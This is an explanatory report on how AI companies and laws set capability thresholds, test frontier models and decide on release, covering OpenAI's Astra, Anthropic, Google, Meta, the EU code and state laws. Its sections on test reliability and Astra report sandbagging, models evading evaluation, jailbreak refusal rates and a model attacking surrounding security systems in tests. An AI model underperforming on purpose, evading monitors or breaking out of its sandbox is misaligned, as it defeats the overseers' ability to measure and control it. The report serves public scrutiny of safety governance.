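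OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars of property damage in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher bar for severe harm, at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures determine which harms the company looks for, but they don't trigger a test, a review or a stop. In the newer document, OpenAI also calls its tiers of cyber ability "measurable thresholds", although it defines them in words, such as the ability to attack "reasonably hardened targets" without human help.

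When OpenAI published the second document, it said the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, the company said it would "evolve" the framework because its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and because there were signs that its next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the plan as a rewrite.

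The rewritten framework does not seem to have appeared by mid-November, so the latest published version appears to be the one from April 2025. In late September OpenAI published guidelines for one stage of training and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated November 18, describes new procedures, including safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees and again before public release. Those reviews do not depend on a model crossing a threshold, much as the specialist in an air ambulance control center checks every flight whatever its score.

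### Test scores

Before releasing a model covered by its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests. It sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the High or Critical level. If the scores stay below their thresholds, the review group may conclude that the model hasn't reached the level and recommend nothing further. Otherwise, the group can decide that the model has reached it or order a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. The scores start the review, but the group decides by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The framework doesn't give the values of the indicative thresholds.

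Test scores are better evidence that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release. If a model has to complete all five alone and succeeds 90 percent of the time at each, it gets through all of them 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), assuming the failures are independent. If it succeeds only 20 percent of the time at one stage, it can't get through all five more than 20 percent of the time, however good it is at the others. This limit is weaker if a human helper can take over the stage at which the model fails.

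OpenAI acknowledges this asymmetry in its governance framework. It also reports that, as a precaution, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. Under this approach, an unclear result leads to safeguards, but false alarms are more common.

### Growth in computing power and elapsed time

A test result applies only to the model tested, so early frameworks set numeric rules for when to test again. Most of these rules were based on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's first framework, a draft from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished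 model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

Each of these numbers triggered a test rather than a stop. If effective compute grows a thousandfold, testing at every doubling takes about ten rounds, at every fourfold increase about five, and at every sixfold increase about four.

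Google's current framework has no such number. A new version of a model needs a full assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Meta publishes a new report when an update to a released model involves "a substantial increase in computing resources" over the total used for the last version it reported on. It also does so when a model crosses a risk threshold or gains significant new tools. OpenAI's framework applies to any release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks its existing safeguards don't address.

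Moving away from compute makes sense because, as OpenAI notes, advances in reasoning can now unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so a model can improve a great deal while its training compute barely grows. But anyone with the training records can check a factor of four, whereas "meaningful" and "plausible" require someone at the company to judge how much a model has changed before the full tests have measured it. Google reduces this problem by checking general benchmarks after each run of later-stage training, and it may add light versions of its danger tests, but people who may be in a hurry still decide whether to run the full assessment.

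Most of the time limits govern how often companies review the frameworks themselves. Google and Meta each promise to do so at least once a year. OpenAI also has a much shorter limit that applies during training. Under the monitoring system it described in August, software that detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Unlike the FAA's 2007 example, this rule makes a pause the default when an alert is unresolved.

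The same monitoring is compulsory whenever a model "of Sol capability or higher" is trained or tested with tools. Sol is an earlier OpenAI model, so staff can apply the cut-off by running Sol and the new model on the same tasks. They still have to choose the tasks, but this is easier than deciding whether a model's help is "meaningful".

### Failure rates for safeguards

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put two failure rates in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. To qualify for deployment, a system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. It also had to give dishonest answers less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Because these were conditions for deployment, a model that failed them had to stay unreleased until xAI fixed the problem.

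A company can measure such rates directly, unlike the risk of a catastrophe. By the rule for rare accidents, about 60 refusals in a row show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 20. The rate's meaning for safety is less clear, because a user can ask again. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 20 chance of success, the chance of at least one answer in 14 attempts is 51 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Real failures are probably not independent. A prompt that gets around the safeguards once may do so nearly every time, and a low average over ordinary requests would hide it. The limit for dishonesty is also lenient, since a model could fail 49 percent of the time and pass.

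OpenAI requires "an efficacy threshold" for each safeguard but sets no general value for it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from April 2025, criticizes the sections on safeguards for not saying how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right for safeguards, since a company that chooses the threshold for each release can always choose one that it meets. OpenAI does require a report on how well the safeguards work and what risk remains, which reviewers can dispute.

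The acceptable failure rate can also depend on competitors. Google considers whether other public models have the same ability with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add less risk. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep stronger safeguards than the other developer.

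### The speed of AI research

Thresholds for AI research come closest to numbers, because speed is easier to count than the usefulness of advice about weapons.

| Threshold | Level | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As if every OpenAI researcher had a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in "1/5th the wall-clock time" of equivalent progress in 2024, for several months | Stop development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
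| Google, acceleration level 1 | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates because of the model's use | Risk review before release or high-risk internal use; stronger security recommended |
| Google, automation level 1 | The model can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost | The same review; the highest security level in the framework recommended |

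OpenAI gives four weeks per model generation as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024. The pace has to last for several months, so if "several" means three, at least three new generations would arrive before the condition is met. OpenAI therefore calls this figure a lagging indicator. The leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, could trigger the stop earlier, but it has no numeric threshold. Google's first level also lags, because a model reaches it only after speeding up progress.

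Anthropic has used a lower multiple, a doubling of the pace of progress. Its October 2024 policy expressed this as two years of average progress within one year. Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute had grown 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Because growth compounds, two years' growth in one year would be 35² = 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

A company that measures a doubling in its rate of progress still has to decide what caused it, because progress also speeds up when a company hires more researchers or buys more chips. To isolate the effect of AI, it would need to know how fast the same people with the same chips would have worked without the model, and nobody runs that experiment for a year. Surveys and timed tasks can help, but researchers may finish individual tasks twice as fast while training runs still hold up the whole project.

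### From a test result to a conclusion

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's safety tests and the decisions based on them, contains both kinds of threshold. Anthropic concluded that the model had reached the first of its two chemical and biological levels, which concerns known kinds of weapon, but not the second, which concerns new kinds. It also concluded that the model had not caused a sustained doubling of research speed.

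Test scores inform the two weapons conclusions, but the levels are defined in words, so someone has to judge whether the scores show the ability described. The second level requires more judgment than the first because the weapon doesn't exist yet, and testers have to use related scientific problems instead. The doubling is a number, but checking whether it has happened requires estimating how fast research would have gone without the model. Someone also has to judge how long the acceleration must last to count as "sustained."

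OpenAI's conclusion about Astra changed over a few weeks. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 7, reported that tests over the previous few days had found significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. Based on these measurements and expert assessments, OpenAI judged that it could not rule out the Critical level, which was enough for it to extend monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. After more tests, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1. The threshold requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A count of exploited systems could inform that decision, but OpenAI still had to judge how many is "many" and how hardened they must be.

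OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. The framework also requires a judgment about whether those protections are sufficient. In April 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra appears to have reached that level before the update.

### Why a test can understate ability

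A low score rules out an ability only if the testers got the model's best performance. A capable model can fail because of weak instructions, a missing tool or too little computing time, or because its safeguards make it refuse a dangerous question it could have answered. A model that solves a task on 10 percent of attempts has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, so an attacker who can recognize a correct answer will succeed much more often than the model's average score suggests.

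OpenAI tests with the most powerful settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the tests should also account for outsiders training it further. Even then, the company treats each result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Meta also usually tests before adding safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the intention not to underestimate a model's full abilities as one element that companies' policies share.

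Better tools won't help if a model recognizes a test and performs worse on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for finding a way of testing that overcomes this, or else assuming a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines advise developers to track how often models recognize tests and to set "specific blocking thresholds", The Indian Express reports. Such a threshold would apply to the test's reliability, so a model could fail it without showing any dangerous ability.

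Sandbagging is most problematic when a test measures deception. A model in the middle tier of OpenAI's loss-of-control scale can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. A low score on a test for this ability could therefore come from a model that has it or from a harmless one. Evidence from ordinary use helps distinguish them, as does inspecting the model's internal activity, which OpenAI now does as part of its monitoring.

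Google allows for some of these errors with alert thresholds. An alert threshold is a test result set below a capability threshold, so that review starts before the capability arrives. Google calls the gap a safety buffer. It has to cover the improvement that could take place before the next full assessment, and it can also cover ability that the test failed to bring out. Google gives no formula, but a simple one would be

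A = T − rt − u

Here T is the score that matches the capability threshold, r is the number of points models gain each month, t is the number of months until the next assessment, and u is the number of points better prompting or tools might add. If T is 80, r is 4, t is 3 and u is 10, the alert should sound at a score of 80 − (4 × 3) − 10 = 58.

If progress doubles to 8 points a month, the company can lower the alert to 46, or keep it at 58 and assess the model every six weeks. Google provides for both responses. T is difficult to find because somebody has to decide which test score corresponds to a threshold described in words. Google's alert thresholds may also draw on expert opinion, so they need not be scores.

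When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the capability threshold and draws up a response, which usually includes safeguards. If Google finds that the risk is acceptable and the capability still distant, it may update the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when the test was too easy, because otherwise every later model would set off the alert. But it also lets Google change the number just after a model has crossed it, so an outsider would need both the old and new values to judge whether Google was correcting the threshold or relaxing its standard.

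### Should the limits be probabilities?

Companies ultimately want to limit the chance of serious harm, and capability thresholds are a proxy for it. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes stating a limit on that chance directly. For example, a company could decide that its model must raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by no more than a given number of percentage points. The paper argues that this is a more principled starting point because a capability matters only for the harm it might lead to. It would also let people compare AI with other hazards.

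Current frameworks already describe the severity of the harms they cover, but they set no numeric limit on how likely those harms may be. OpenAI's governance framework uses almost the same number of deaths as HSE's criterion for major industrial sites, but it has no equivalent of HSE's maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. The company does say that it estimates both the severity and the probability of some harms. Google requires safeguards to reduce the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level" but doesn't define that level.

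A complete limit would do something the current ones can't, which is to show how good the safeguards have to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year try to use a model for an attack that could kill 50 people. The safeguards fail for 1 in 20 of them, and the model's help raises the chance of success by 1 in 1,000 for each person who gets it:

100 × 1/20 × 1/1,000 = 1/200

The model would add one expected attack every 200 years. If the company borrowed HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000, that risk would be 25 times too high. To meet the limit, the safeguards could fail for no more than 1 in 500 people. A failure rate of 1 in 20 might be acceptable for a model that gives less help or has fewer malicious users, so nobody can judge from the failure rate alone whether the risk is acceptable.

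Two of the three inputs are close to guesses. If the number of attempts and the effect of the model's help could each be ten times higher or lower, the estimate ranges from one attack every 20,000 years to one every two years. The limit lies well inside that range, so two analysts could reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake. The nuclear engineers' method of counting component failures is of little use here, because AI misuse offers few such failures to count and attackers change their methods in response to safeguards.

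OpenAI and Google also acknowledge limits in their own safety evidence. OpenAI calls safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, an "aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Google warns that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

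Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung largely accept this objection. They recommend that companies state a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and for now base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. If risk estimates become more reliable, they say, risk thresholds should guide decisions more directly. They also argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, since most of the people who bear the risk are outside the company.

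Their compromise is sensible, but the risk threshold constrains a company only if it publishes the calculation that links the two. In the example above, the release depends on an estimate of about 100 attackers a year rather than 1,000. A critic can challenge that estimate, and the company can revise it when evidence of misuse comes in. A threshold of "meaningful assistance" involves similar assumptions about who would use the help and how often they would succeed, but does not state them.

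## Who reviews an AI model that reaches a threshold, and can they stop its release?

When a model reaches a capability threshold, a safety group or officer at the company reviews it and advises on its release, but executives who also want the model to succeed usually make the final decision. OpenAI's board can overrule the executives. The other companies' policies give their boards less explicit powers.

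The table compares the four companies' written procedures. Anthropic's entries come from the policy it adopted in October 2024, and Google DeepMind's from the February 2025 version of Google's framework.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Staff | Staff | Staff | Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues and outside experts | Not stated | Research, product and specialist reviewers |
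| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council | Chief AI Officer |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board | Nobody named, but the board sees it before release | Nobody named | Nobody named; the board has general oversight |
| Does the reviewer answer to the person who decides? | Yes, the company's leaders appoint the group | The officer is one of the two who decide | The councils are part of the company | Yes, the Chief AI Officer supervises the director |

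### Who can say no

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of staff from several departments. Once it decides that a model has crossed a threshold, it examines the report on the safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. Under OpenAI's framework, the group's recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

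The company's leaders may reject that advice, but the board and its Safety and Security Committee can stop a release against their wishes. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported that OpenAI was making this committee independent, with the power to delay a release until the model met safety criteria. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced terms under which the committee can halt a release even if it would be allowed under the risk thresholds.

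The committee can use this power only if it learns about a problem in time. OpenAI's employees may request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with highly sensitive information left out. This makes it harder for executives to overrule the group quietly. But the staff who run the tests have become less separate from those who build the models. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety department under the vice president of research and safety. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that this would give safety engineers a say much earlier in a model's development. Earlier involvement is an advantage, but the engineers now answer to someone who is also responsible for research.

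At Anthropic, the first Responsible Scaling Officer under the 2024 policy was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. Before releasing a model, he and the chief executive had to share their decision, the evidence and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic designed the Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, to elect a majority of the board. The Trust could therefore replace directors who tolerated a reckless release, but the procedure did not let it veto the release. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust can request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers.

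Meta's framework is inconsistent about who approves a release. One passage allows either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk to approve it, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. In 2025, Meta gave that post to Alexandr Wang, who also took charge of the laboratory that builds its models. Meta is developing a procedure for employees to report violations of the framework anonymously, but every report would go to both of these officials and an internal governance team, even if the report alleged that one of the officials had approved a model improperly.

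Under Google's 2025 framework, three internal councils had to approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. They were DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, a Google compliance council, and the AGI Safety Council, which DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg led. The framework did not specify which council would make the final decision if they disagreed.

### Reviews before internal use

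For most models, OpenAI's 2025 framework focused on review before public release. But a company's own staff can also use a dangerous model, with access that outside customers never get. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI employees can let a model use the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. The safety review that OpenAI now requires before internal use therefore matters as much as the one before public release.

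OpenAI says in its November 2026 post that its determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, so a model could enter internal use without the group seeing it. OpenAI requires a review at this step but does not commit to a named reviewer. It has made stopping easier with a system called Control Room, which can halt further output from research work within 35 seconds of a stop order.

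If a model is reasonably likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than earlier ones, Meta makes a preliminary assessment before trying the model on a small share of users. For models used by its own staff, Meta promises regular risk assessments and, where appropriate, summaries for the authorities. These can reveal a problem, but they don't require anyone to approve a model before employees start using it.

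### When nobody can rule a threshold out

Test results often leave it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold, so a company has to decide what to do in the meantime. Suppose the threshold is a score of 80 on some test, and a model scores 72 with a margin of error of 12 points, so its true score lies between 60 and 84. A company that requires proof before adding safeguards would add none, because the bottom of the range is below 80, but a company that adds them whenever it cannot rule out the threshold would do so, because the top of the range is above 80.

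Under the first rule, people who want safeguards have to show that the model is dangerous, while under the second, people who want to do without them have to show that it isn't.

The choice of rule also affects how hard a company tries to find out whether its model has reached the threshold. With four times as many test questions, the margin would shrink to about 6 points. If the score stayed at 72, the range would be 66 to 78, which is entirely below the threshold. A company that wants to avoid the cost of safeguards therefore has a reason to run the extra tests under the second rule, while under the first it benefits from leaving the answer uncertain.

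The comparison used for flight reviews supports the second rule when the possible harm is very large. If a dangerous release would do 50 times as much harm as unnecessary safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent that harm, they are worth adding once the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 1 in 50. But "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability, and no test can show with complete certainty that a model is below a threshold, so someone at the company still has to decide how much doubt to accept.

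Anthropic wrote this burden of proof into its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the version in force in May 2025, a model could keep the company's ordinary safeguards, known as ASL-2, only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. OpenAI's written commitment is weaker because its framework has staff start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, rather than when it possibly could. OpenAI's governance framework describes the stricter rule only as past practice, so the company could abandon it without breaking a promise.

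### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which included stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and measures to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had shown that its earlier models were far enough below the weapons threshold, but it could not show this for Opus 4. It had not concluded that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 the same day.

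Anthropic could release both models, because the policy allowed the release of a model above the threshold once the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not put them in place immediately, it had to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The threshold therefore determined which precautions a model needed, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether Anthropic had taken them.

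A rule of this kind becomes less informative as models improve. Once a company can no longer rule out that one flagship model has reached a threshold, it probably won't be able to rule it out for the next, and every later model gets the same safeguards whether or not it needs them. The company then has to test for the next threshold up, where a mistake could do more harm.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

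OpenAI applied the rule to a higher level of danger with Astra. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It extended its monitoring and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. On August 18, OpenAI reported that a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems.

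The formal finding came on September 1, 25 days after the first announcement. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI generalized from these few examples to the "many" systems specified in the threshold.

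In the same post, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were already sufficient for release. The formal finding itself seems to have caused no delay, because OpenAI had already held up parts of Astra's development and release over its doubt in August. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it could have spent another 25 days working under weaker controls on a model that turned out to be Critical.

Once a company assumes that a model is dangerous, the question is whether its safeguards work. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Other safeguards, such as filters and account monitoring, have to stop the remaining 8.5 percent of requests to Astra. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding security systems when they couldn't solve a task. GPT-5.6 Sol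 tried to in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. The post doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't work out how high Astra's true rate could be.

OpenAI also restricted the release. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes a further check during use. If the monitoring system flags an action in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review it before the model continues. If the action comes from software that connects to Astra directly, the task stops. In ChatGPT, the reviewer is the person who wants the task finished, much like a pilot who scores the risk of his own flight.

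OpenAI presented both conclusions about Astra as the company's own. It did not report what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the board's committee took part, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone argued against the release.

### Outside assessors

Independent assessors could help answer such questions. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to have outside evaluators work inside the company, and promised them "employee-like access". In mid-November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, describe the arrangements.

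| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A second assessment, of monitoring, depends on agreement about its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
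| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Depending on the assessment, OpenAI may give Apollo access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and let it talk to researchers. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

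These terms are better than earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on the evaluation before publication. In a pilot from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, whose work devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The researchers had no independent right to disclose what OpenAI had removed.

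Conversations with employees are more restricted. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, so such an employee cannot warn Apollo about a hurried review without the company's knowledge. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

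Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators until the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support his main point, since they require assessors to get permission to speak to staff and an ordinary employee doesn't need it. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

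A more basic problem, according to Mowshowitz, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor could study the models for months without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed one before release. The closest thing to such a check is a second Transluce assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, which is supposed to cover how OpenAI uses test results in release decisions. The assessors can publish criticism, but the announced terms give them no power to hold back a model.

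## Does any law or shared standard make the review of AI models compulsory?

No EU or US state law on frontier AI requires an official to approve a model before its release, or requires a named person at the company to do so when a measure crosses a set value. The numbers in these laws determine which developers must publish documents, notify an authority, test their models or undergo an audit. The EU comes closest to a compulsory review, through a voluntary code whose signatories promise not to release a model until they have judged its risks acceptable.

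### What the legal numbers trigger

Most of the thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but otherwise must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

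California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect in January 2027.

| Duty | EU AI Act, above 10²⁵ | California, above 10²⁶ | New York, above 10²⁶ |
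|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Nothing extra at this number | A report with each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework | Much the same as California |
| Notify | The Commission, within two weeks; also serious incidents | The state, usually within 15 days of a serious incident | The state, within 72 hours of a serious incident |
| Evaluate | Yes, including attempts to make the model misbehave | As the developer's own framework provides | As the developer's own framework provides |
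| Undergo an outside audit | No | No | No |
| Get an official's approval before release | No | No | No |

Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. An audit can reveal that a company skipped a review it had promised, though usually only after the model is in use.

The revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from paperwork but doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A developer with $400 million in revenue could train the same model as a larger rival without having to publish a safety framework.

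New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The text set a hard limit, but developers would have been the first to judge whether a risk was unreasonable. The governor's amendments removed the ban.

### The EU's code and the Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the guidance on how to decide whether to release a model is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

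Under the code, a company writes a framework that divides each systemic risk into measurable tiers, based on what a model can do. Before placing a model on the market, the company tests it, compares the results with the tiers, allows a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must not release the model. Outside evaluators must usually test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The company also sends the Commission's AI Office a report justifying its decision, normally by the day of release.

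The company sets its own cut-off and its own people decide what to do when a risk exceeds it, as under the air ambulance rule. The AI Office receives the company's method but, unlike the FAA, does not have to approve it.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the Commission has to decide to use these powers, so a release goes ahead by default, unlike an air ambulance flight above the threshold, which must be reviewed first.

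### When a company's own policy becomes binding

California requires large AI developers to publish their own frameworks and follow them, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, and how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. If the framework requires the chief executive to approve any model above a threshold, skipping that approval could break the law, but the state has little to enforce if the framework only allows staff to consult a committee.

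Companies can therefore reduce their legal exposure by promising less, or by putting their promises in a different document. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that the company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company's governance framework likewise applies only the "relevant parts" of its approach. As a result, California may be unable to enforce a commitment that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*.

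### Why lawmakers count compute

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, which is useful for a law that wants notice of a powerful model before anyone can test it. For the usual kind of language model, a standard approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and well below California's. An inspector could check this figure against the number of chips used and how long they ran.

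However, the count is a poor measure of what the model can do. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a rate invented for illustration. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would then take about 6 × 10²⁴ in 2030, below both thresholds. A compute threshold also misses a small model trained specifically on dangerous biology and flags harmless large models. AI companies have mostly dropped compute triggers from their own frameworks for similar reasons.

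The European Commission can correct some of these errors by designating a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, or by changing the threshold. With those corrections, compute is a reasonable way to decide which developers should report to an authority, but it would be a poor way to decide which models to stop.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure of the model itself. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next token in text that it did not see in training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains the idea in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, dated November 22, and gives the company's scores as logarithms:

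log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, and n is the number of tokens. Lower scores are better. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems scored about 0.76. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70, which correspond to a probability of roughly 50 percent.

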